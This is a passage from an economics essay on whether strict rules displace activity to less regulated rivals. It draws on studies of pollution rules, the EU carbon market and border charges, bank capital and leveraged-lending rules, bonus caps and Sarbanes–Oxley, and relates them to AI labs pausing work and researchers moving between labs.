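Strict pollution rules drive away more industry when there is a less strict place nearby. In New York State during the 1980s, counties with strict air pollution rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than counties with looser ones. A company that moves to the next county can keep its customers and many of its workers. The figure probably overstates the total loss, because a plant that chose a lax county over a strict one both lowered the strict county's count and raised the lax county's. But it is a better guide to how AI researchers might move than the international figures are, since OpenAI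 and Anthropic are in the same city and an engineer can switch between them without moving house.

Enforcement may also matter more than the written rules. One study in the review found that American multinationals expanded more in countries that enforced their environmental laws weakly, but not in countries whose laws were weaker on paper. If AI is similar, scores like SaferAI's, which rate companies' written safety policies, could be a poor guide to where displaced work goes.

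### Three studies of Europe's carbon market

Since 2005, power stations and large factories in Europe have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits, lets companies trade them, and gives free ones to industries it thinks might otherwise leave. Three large studies of this market seem to have conflicting results on whether it has moved emissions elsewhere.

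*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region for 2007 to 2014. Europe's carbon market covered 261 of these companies. If those 261 had moved production abroad, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies, but it did not. The covered companies cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to the others, with no significant increase elsewhere. The data could rule out a leakage rate above about 14%.

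Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found that European carbon pricing displaced emissions within multinationals to their African subsidiaries. They located thousands of these subsidiaries and estimated the emissions around each one from 2010 to 2019. Emissions were more than 2% higher around subsidiaries whose parent company was one standard deviation more exposed to European carbon prices. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, when Germany had no equivalent, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries rose about 2.4% more than emissions around German-owned ones.

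These emissions are estimates. The database divides national totals among squares about 11 kilometres wide, using maps of population, roads and companies, so an increase near a subsidiary could come from a neighbouring factory. But the companies also invested less in Europe without investing less worldwide, which suggests that some of their work did move.

Companies can also displace emissions by changing suppliers, without moving their own production. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) estimates that the carbon market raised the share of French manufacturers' imports that came from outside the EU from 29.7% to 34% for the goods it covers, such as steel, cement and glass. The paper compared these with goods from the same countries that the market does not cover. This accounts for the general growth of trade with China, for example, but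 the estimate would be too high if Chinese steelmakers had become more competitive for reasons unrelated to the carbon market.

| Study | Period | Displacement it could detect | Displacement it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | 2007–2014 | Emissions moving between a company's own sites | Sales lost to foreign competitors |
| Känzig and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Emissions rising around African subsidiaries | Moves within a company to other continents |
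| Coster and colleagues | 2004–2019 | French manufacturers switching to suppliers outside the EU | New factories abroad that serve other customers |

The different channels explain much of the conflict. When a French carmaker replaces German steel with Turkish steel, it adds to the displacement that Coster and colleagues measured. But if the German and Turkish steelmakers are separate companies, neither has moved emissions between its own sites.

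The results for multinationals are harder to reconcile, because both studies looked inside companies and their periods overlap. Both could still be right, since a small percentage rise in a company's African emissions may be far fewer tonnes than its European cuts. Suppose a company emits a million tonnes in Europe and 100,000 in Africa. If its European emissions fall by 9% and its African emissions rise by 2%, it cuts 90,000 tonnes and adds 2,000. Its leakage rate is then about 2%, far below the 14% that the reported data could rule out. However, Känzig and colleagues also found that total emissions were about 5% higher in low-income countries whose exposure to European carbon prices was one standard deviation greater. That could mean much more leakage, though some of it would be outside the multinationals.

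Timing also explains part of the difference. Permits cost only about €10 on average between 2007 and 2014, and many companies got theirs free. By 2019 the price was about €24, so the later studies cover years when companies had more reason to move. But price can't be the whole explanation, because Coster and colleagues found significant leakage from 2013 onwards, and a permit cost only about €4 that year. Buyers may have been preparing for stricter rules, or something other than the carbon market may have changed where they bought their supplies.

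### What 64 studies show together

The review by Chen and colleagues covers 64 studies of carbon markets around the world, including the modelling studies behind the average leakage rate of 27%. Observed data show less displacement than the models through most channels. On average, carbon markets had no significant effect on international trade or on emissions within companies, but they did push new investment elsewhere. A company can keep an old steel mill running for decades and still build its next one abroad. Likewise, an AI lab could keep nearly all its staff during a pause but lose the next group of graduates, and a count of departures would not include them.

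Studies disagree about which companies invest abroad. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, conclude that energy-intensive companies are more likely to do so because they need more permits. But research on German companies, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, found no increase in foreign investment by the vast majority and a particularly small effect in energy-intensive industries, where moving is expensive. Companies with high carbon costs often have a lot of money tied up in their plants, so the most likely to leave would be those with high carbon costs but little invested in their plants.

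The 27% leakage rate is measured in tonnes of emissions, not tonnes of steel, so it already includes any difference in how dirty the producers are. In the break-even rule, it is therefore equivalent to *d·r*₂/*r*₁ rather than *d* alone. At 27%, the policy keeps 73% of its intended benefit. If foreign producers emit 1.5 times as much per unit, only 18% of the production has moved.

On this measure, restraint backfires only when leakage exceeds 100%. None of the 25 modelling studies with comparable rates estimated leakage that high, although according to one study of American electricity, total leakage could exceed 100% once extra coal exports and gas production are counted. The evidence on carbon pricing therefore fits the weak form of the displacement claim far better than the strong form.

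The number of countries taking part affects leakage more than the carbon price, which made almost no difference in the models. In those models, leakage fell by 4.7 percentage points for every ten points of world emissions covered, so at that rate a scheme would have to cover another 57% of world emissions to eliminate average leakage of 27%. But adding the right country can reduce leakage by much more than average. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined Europe's efforts. For AI, this suggests that an agreement between the two leading labs would do more than one between a leading lab and several small ones, though we can't estimate how much more from these figures.

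Observed data also show that cheap permits do not guarantee low leakage. In China's regional trial schemes, companies moved emissions to unregulated sister companies even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, presumably by applying what they had learned at the regulated ones.

### Charging at the border

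A carbon price raises costs for European producers but not for foreign producers who sell to the same customers. The EU's border charge on imports, which applies from 2026, is meant to close this gap.

Suppose a tonne of steel costs €600 from a European mill and €550 from a foreign one. Making it emits one tonne of carbon dioxide in Europe and two abroad. A carbon price of €100 per tonne in Europe raises the European price to €700, so the foreign steel is €150 cheaper instead of €50. A border charge at the same rate adds €200 to the foreign steel, which then costs €750. European steel is now cheaper, so the charge more than reverses the displacement by also drawing in customers who would have bought foreign steel before the carbon price.

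Coster and colleagues simulated this for French manufacturing, also with a carbon price of €100.

| Change relative to no carbon price | Carbon price alone | With a border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from producing French manufacturers' supplies | −0.42% | −3.07% |
| Price of manufactured goods | +0.87% | +1.42% |
| Sourcing of covered goods | Moves outside the EU | Moves back towards France |

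The carbon price cut emissions about seven times as much with the border charge as without it. Most of the fall in imports came from Russia and China, whose producers emit more carbon per unit. But the model covers only one country and holds French manufacturers' total spending constant. Russian mills might sell the same steel to India instead, so world emissions may not fall as much as emissions in French supply chains. Consumers would also pay more, and by the model's estimate this would slightly outweigh their benefit from lower emissions.

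In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges and similar protections lowered leakage from 27% by about nine percentage points on average. That reduction is substantial, but smaller than the full reversal in the French simulation.

### When strict rules help producers

Some economists think that strict rules can make companies more competitive. In the 1990s, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that companies often overlook ways to save energy and materials until a rule forces them to look for them. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis predicts only that good rules encourage innovation, while the strong form predicts that the savings exceed the cost of complying.

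There is good evidence for the weak form. Companies in Europe's carbon market increased their innovation in low-carbon technology by 30% relative to similar companies outside it. But Dechezleprêtre and Sato found little support for the strong form. Cleaner inventions sometimes replaced other useful ones, and the savings from them generally did not cover the cost of complying with the rules. Refineries around Los Angeles are a possible exception. Their productivity fell when the area tightened its air pollution rules, but after a few years it was higher than at other American refineries.

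Genentech's synthetic insulin gene may be an example from biotechnology of restrictions leading to gains that offset their burden, since the rules on natural genes helped push the company towards a faster method. But we can't infer from one success how often restraint has this effect. Porter and van der Linde also expected countries that regulated early to gain an advantage when others followed. As of 2017, Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested whether this happens in the long run. An AI lab that expects its safeguards to become a selling point is relying on a similar prediction.

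Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cleaner cars to sell in California, and other states then adopted its standards. The California effect is similar to the Brussels effect, but the term puts more emphasis on other governments copying the rules. New York's AI transparency law, which is similar to California's SB 53, may be an early example.

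The California effect depends on regulating the product. *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017), a briefing from the International Council on Clean Transportation, acknowledges that rules on manufacturing may encourage companies to relocate. But moving a factory from Los Angeles to Tijuana doesn't exempt a carmaker from exhaust standards on the cars it sells in Los Angeles. Those standards don't limit pollution from the factory itself. For AI, a rule on models sold in California could spread through the California effect, but a rule on training runs in California might not.

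*Trade Liberalization, Transboundary Pollution and Market Size* (Forslid, Okubo and Sanctuary, 2017) presents a theoretical model in which freer trade can lead companies to move towards a large country despite its higher emissions tax, because they want to be near most of their customers. Global emissions then fall in the model. AI labs have less reason to locate near their customers, since they can deliver a model anywhere over the internet, but they do gain from being near investors and other researchers, as the biotechnology companies in Cambridge did.

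### Why researchers are not like factories

Low leakage rates in heavy industry should not reassure a lab that plans to pause, because steel mills are expensive to replace and hard to move, whereas a researcher can join a rival within weeks. Data centres are more like steel mills in this respect.

Researchers also care about what they work on. A company with dirty plants has no reason to welcome a carbon price, apart from any savings the price might lead it to find, whereas some researchers prefer a lab because it turns down certain work. Restraint can therefore attract researchers as well as drive them away, and pollution studies can't show which effect is larger.

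Losing a researcher to a rival also differs from losing an order for steel. If a customer buys a tonne of steel abroad, the foreign mill makes about one extra tonne. But a researcher who knows how to train models more efficiently can teach a whole team, and the rival keeps that knowledge even if the researcher later leaves. The rival's extra work could then exceed the work the first lab gave up, so the displacement rate for research could be above 1 even if only a few people moved.

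Finally, border charges do not apply to people. A government can require every model sold in its territory to meet the same safety standard, wherever the developer trained it. This would stop a careless lab from winning customers there by skipping safeguards, much as the border charge stops a foreign mill from winning them by ignoring its carbon emissions. But it would not stop a researcher from leaving a paused lab for one that is still training models, particularly if the new employer keeps its most capable models for its own use.

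## Bank rules and lending by firms outside them

A company that one bank turns away can often borrow from another lender within weeks, so borrowers are more like an AI lab's customers than like heavy industry. Regulators keep detailed records of bank lending, which lets economists estimate how much of it moves when rules restrain only some lenders. In Britain, they estimated that about a third moved. In the United States, two regulators eventually withdrew their limits on risky corporate loans, partly because the lending had moved.

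### Britain's bank-by-bank requirements

A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, that it must fund with shareholders' money instead of deposits or other debt. Shareholders' money absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. But it costs more to raise than debt, so a bank may respond to a higher requirement by lending less. For example, £10.80 of shareholders' money can support £100 of risk-weighted loans if the requirement is 10.8%, but only about £91.50 if it is 11.8%.

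Most countries set the same minimum capital requirement, 8%, for all their banks. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) instead set a separate minimum for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%, and sometimes revised it. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used 132 of these revisions as an experiment. The FSA based these decisions mostly on how a bank organised itself and reported its business, not on how its loans were performing, so a fall in lending after a revision was probably a response to the new requirement rather than to bad loans. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending to businesses grew by 5.7 to 8 percentage points less than it otherwise would have.

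The FSA's requirements covered 104 banks, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not the 173 branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' rules. A branch and a subsidiary could therefore compete for the same borrower under different requirements.

To find out whether the branches took up the lost business, Aiyar and colleagues worked out which of 14 sectors each branch lent to, and how much the requirements had changed for the regulated banks lending to those sectors. They then used only the part of the banks' lending that these changes could explain, so that a boom that raised lending everywhere would not distort the result. When the requirements cut regulated banks' lending by 1%, the branches' lending rose by about 3%. Because the branches were much smaller, these percentages represent very different amounts of money.

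| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 104 | 173 |
| Average business lending | £9.5 billion | £0.63 billion |
| Total | £988 billion | £109 billion |
| Change when requirements tighten | −1% | +3% |
| Change in pounds | −£9.9 billion | +£3.3 billion |

Dividing £3.3 billion by £9.9 billion gives a displacement rate of about 0.33. This figure is rough because it comes from multiplying averages. It is probably too low for lending as a whole, because it leaves out corporate bonds and loans made from abroad. But Aiyar and colleagues expected the branches to account for most of the displacement, because lenders usually need local knowledge to judge a borrower.

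The business went to lenders with looser requirements. Regulated banks did not significantly increase their lending when a regulated competitor's requirement rose, perhaps because their own minimum averaged about 11%, compared with 8% for the branches. The branches could operate with a thinner cushion against losses, but the study did not measure how much more harm their loans might cause. Under the break-even rule, the branches would have to be about three times as risky as the regulated banks for the requirements to backfire.

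Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. Preliminary work by Aiyar and colleagues suggested that these groups moved loans from the subsidiary's books to the branch's, and that lending shifted more within these groups than between unrelated lenders. An AI company with offices in several countries could similarly move a restricted project to another office without losing any staff or customers to a rival.

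### Reciprocity

Bank regulators have a remedy for this kind of displacement, called reciprocity. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a country can require banks to hold extra capital during a lending boom, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Other countries' regulators then apply the same rate to their own banks' loans to borrowers in that country.

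Suppose Britain sets its buffer at 2% and Germany sets its own at zero. A German bank with half its relevant loans in Britain and half in Germany must hold a buffer of 1%. If it lends another £100 million in Britain, whether through a London branch or directly from Frankfurt, that loan carries the 2% rate. The German bank no longer gains an advantage from the British buffer, and Britain needs no authority over the bank's headquarters.

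Reciprocity brings more firms under a rule, and wider coverage also reduced leakage in the carbon-market models. It can cover more activity than a border charge because the company's home regulator enforces it and can inspect the company's records. For AI, one government could check a lab's training runs on behalf of another, including runs for models the lab never intends to sell. But both governments would have to want the rule and have inspectors who could tell whether a lab was complying.

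Basel's reciprocity also applies only to banks. A borrower can still turn to an investment fund or a finance company, as many American borrowers did after 2014.

### The American guidance on risky loans

In March 2013, three American regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wanted banks to define such loans consistently, limit their exposure and check that borrowers could pay down their debts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the regulators expanded the guidance considerably in November 2014 with answers to common questions, and enforced it severely.

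Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance reduced leveraged lending mainly at large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators' answers had clarified it. As with pollution rules, enforcement seems to have mattered more than the wording. Some of the lending then moved to nonbanks, such as hedge funds, private equity funds and finance companies, which the guidance did not cover.

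Biswas, Ozkan and Yin (2025), in *Non-bank lending and firm performance*, compared borrowers in states whose bank regulators were strict with borrowers in other states. After the clarification, a loan in a strict state became 5.6 percentage points more likely to have a nonbank among its lead arrangers, the lenders that organise a loan and negotiate its terms. That is a big change, since only about 10% of the leveraged loans in their 1997–2016 sample had one. But the total supply of these loans also fell in the strict states, so nonbanks appear to have replaced only part of the lending that banks gave up.

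### Were the nonbanks less careful?

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks' lending policies were looser than banks'. If that is right, the guidance moved loans to lenders that were about as careful as banks in choosing borrowers and setting terms.

Biswas and colleagues' findings are less reassuring. They weighted their sample so that the banks' borrowers matched the nonbanks' borrowers in size, debt, profits and other respects before the loan. Over the next three years, the nonbanks' borrowers had annual profits, as a share of assets, about 1.1 percentage points lower than the banks' borrowers, or about a tenth of the 10.6% average. Their share prices and profits also varied more, and they spent more on buying other companies in the first year.

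The likely reason is that the nonbanks monitored borrowers less closely after lending to them. Their loans ran longer and were about seven percentage points less likely to include financial covenants, which are promises to keep debts or profits within agreed limits. A covenant gives a lender a reason to check the borrower's accounts and a right to intervene early. Companies that borrowed from both banks and nonbanks in the same year did not have significantly lower profits, which suggests that monitoring by one lender was enough.

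The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A lender can be strict about whom it lends to but do little to monitor how the borrower uses the money. The nonbanks also charged about 0.77 percentage points more interest and asked for collateral more often, which protected them in other ways. An AI company could similarly test a model thoroughly before release but monitor its customers poorly, and a rating based on its tests would not reflect the poor monitoring.

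Matching can't remove every difference between borrowers, so Biswas and colleagues also used the guidance as a test. Profits in strict and lenient states followed similar trends until November 2014. Afterwards, quarterly profits in strict states fell by 0.3% of assets more than in lenient states, about a tenth of their usual level, and share prices became more volatile. No such change followed the original guidance in 2013, when banks had not yet cut their lending.

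This result is weaker evidence about nonbanks than it looks. Some companies in the strict states lost credit altogether, which could have hurt their profits even if nonbanks had watched their borrowers closely. Oil prices also collapsed in late 2014, and the test did not control for industry-specific shocks. If the strict states had more oil companies, some of the fall in profits would have been unrelated to the guidance.

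Lending to less profitable borrowers also doesn't necessarily increase the danger to the financial system, which regulators wanted to reduce. When a bank's loans fail, the bank may be unable to repay its depositors. Many nonbanks instead use money that investors have agreed to leave in place for years. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *When regulation reshapes markets* that some risky lending is better kept outside banks for this reason. On that view, a loan that moves to a nonbank could perform worse and still pose less risk to everyone else.

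### How the risk returned to the banks

That benefit is smaller if the nonbanks get their money from banks. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged loans. They called this a "revolving door" of risk and doubted whether the guidance had made the financial system safer, though it had cut the banks' own leveraged lending.

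Some of the risk does stay outside the banks. Suppose a bank stops making $100 million of leveraged loans, and a fund makes the same loans with $40 million from its investors and $60 million borrowed from the bank. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the investors bear the whole $20 million loss, which the bank would have borne if it had made the loans itself. The bank loses money only if losses exceed 40%. It is safer than before, unless it uses the money it has freed to lend to more funds of the same kind, which might all get into trouble at once.

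Bowman said that bank loans to nonbank financial companies had grown faster than any other type of bank loan over the past decade. She thought losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger the banks, but said the Federal Reserve's data were too coarse to show how much banks had lent to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that a Boston Fed study also found that bank lending to private credit was growing and that information about it was limited.

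Officials had not settled the question by October 2026. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Four days later, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued their private-credit loans.

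### Why two regulators withdrew the guidance

The guidance lost much of its authority long before it was withdrawn. In October 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was legally a rule and that the regulators should have submitted it to Congress, which they had not done. In 2018, the head of the OCC said banks with enough capital did not need to follow it. In November 2025, members of Congress complained that examiners were still enforcing it.

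On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance. In a joint statement published by the OCC (2025), they said it had caused a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending and pushed the business "outside of the regulatory perimeter". They also objected that it covered some loans to financially strong companies, and acknowledged the failure to submit it to Congress. They replaced it with eight general principles and let each bank define "leveraged loan" for itself. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its version at the time.

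The regulators' first reason resembles Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its promise to pause and has a similar gap. In their statement, the regulators gave no estimate of how much lending stopped altogether, how risky the nonbanks were, or how much of the risk returned to banks through their loans to nonbanks.

Bowman reported that banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, and blamed several rules introduced after the financial crisis. That fall is also poor evidence against the leveraged lending guidance, which probably accounts for only a small part of it because the guidance covered one kind of loan and was in legal doubt from 2017.

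Officials have drawn opposite lessons from the growth of private credit. Banking Dive reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw it as a sign that regulators had overburdened the banks. Former FDIC chair Martin Gruenberg pointed out that the firms taking over this lending faced much lighter regulation, and that some had large debts and close ties to banks. Bessent's view supports loosening the rules for banks, while Gruenberg's concern is a reason to extend oversight to their competitors. Either policy could bring lending back to banks, but looser rules would also raise the banks' own risk, *r*₁.

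The Federal Reserve has proposed cutting the risk weight on bank loans to financially strong companies from 100% to 65%. At a 10% capital requirement, a bank would then need $6.5 million of capital for a $100 million loan, instead of $10 million. Bowman expects this to help banks compete, since the current rules treat loans to private credit funds more favourably than direct loans to such companies. The largest banks would also have to report more about the nonbanks they lend to. But experts cited in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) say other parts of the proposals could also make financing private credit more attractive.

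### The EU's cap on bonuses

Bank rules can also affect where people work. From 2014, the EU capped bonuses for senior bankers and others who could expose a bank to serious losses. The cap was a year's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Lawmakers hoped bankers would take fewer risks if less of their income depended on short-term profits. Critics, including the economist Kevin Murphy in *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* (2013), predicted that banks would raise fixed pay and find it harder to attract talented people.

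Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner tested these predictions in *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023). Executives left EU banks at a higher rate after the cap, but the increase came mainly from chief executives of poorly performing banks. Some of them may have lost their jobs for that reason. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the cap drove away the most capable people.

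Banks also made up for the lost bonuses with higher fixed pay. If a banker had earned €500,000 in salary and €1.5 million in bonus, the bank could, with shareholders' approval, keep the total at €2 million by paying a salary of about €667,000 and a bonus of €1.33 million. The banker would have little reason to leave, but the bank would have to pay the higher salary even in a bad year. Colonnello and his co-authors found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, though they considered this evidence only suggestive. Bankers may have stayed because the cap changed so little.

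An earlier British code on bankers' pay had a stronger effect. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021) found that more chief executives left British banks without being forced out, compared with other British companies, but the banks also contributed less risk to the financial system. Britain scrapped the EU cap in October 2023, partly because it had pushed up fixed salaries.

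Both studies are about top executives, who are a small group and may find it harder to change jobs than traders or AI researchers do. The cap also did not change bankers' work, whereas a pause at an AI lab would take away researchers' work.

### Why some companies choose stricter rules

Financial rules can attract business as well as drive it away. Many foreign companies choose to list their shares on a major American exchange, even though they must then follow American disclosure rules, which are often stricter than those at home. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz found in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004) that at the end of 1997, foreign companies with shares traded in the United States were worth 16.5% more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries. For those on the major exchanges, where the rules were strictest, the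 difference was 37%.

They suggested that strict rules make a company's promises to investors more believable. In many countries, a controlling shareholder can divert money from a company at the other owners' expense. An American listing makes this harder, so outside investors will pay more for the shares and the company can raise money to grow.

A controlling shareholder accepts this limit only if the gain outweighs the loss. Suppose an owner holds 40% of a company worth $100 million and can divert $5 million from it. If listing abroad would raise the company's value by 16.5%, the owner's stake would gain $6.6 million, which is more than the $5 million lost. An owner with a 20% stake would gain only $3.3 million and would not list abroad.

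This choice also makes the premium hard to interpret. Companies with good prospects gain the most from outside money, so they are more likely to list, and they would be worth more anyway. Doidge and his co-authors adjusted for differences such as past sales growth, but no adjustment can fully account for what owners know about their company's future. The 37% therefore does not measure what an average company would gain by accepting stricter rules.

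### The dispute over Sarbanes–Oxley

In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires executives to certify their company's accounts and companies to assess their internal financial controls. The law also covers foreign companies listed on American exchanges. When fewer foreign companies listed in New York in the following years, critics blamed the law and warned that London was taking the business.

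Kate Litvak found some support for the critics in *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Non-US Companies Cross-Listed in the US* (2007). As news emerged that the law would apply to foreign companies, the share prices of those it covered fell relative to the share prices of similar companies it did not cover. Investors apparently expected the law's costs to exceed its benefits.

Doidge and his co-authors disagreed in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (2009). Foreign listings had also fallen on London's main market, and they attributed the decline to changes in the companies that might have listed. After accounting for these changes, they found no shortfall in New York that they could link to the law. Foreign companies listed on American exchanges were still worth more than those that weren't, and the premium had not fallen significantly. A listing on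 London's main market brought no premium in any year from 1990 to 2005.

The law did seem to divert smaller companies. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan found in *Regulation and Bonding* (2008) that large foreign companies were about as likely after the law as before it to choose an American exchange over London's main market. Small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's lightly regulated Alternative Investment Market. The large fixed costs of compliance could explain the difference. Compliance costing $2 million a year would take 2% of the value of a $100 million company but only 0.02% of the value of a $10 billion one. An AI safety law with high fixed costs might similarly drive away start-ups but not frontier labs.

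In 2007, American regulators made it easier for foreign companies to leave U.S. stock markets, and many did. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz concluded in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010) that those that left generally no longer needed outside money to grow. Strict rules had been worth accepting to win investors' trust, but they became a burden once a company could fund its own growth.
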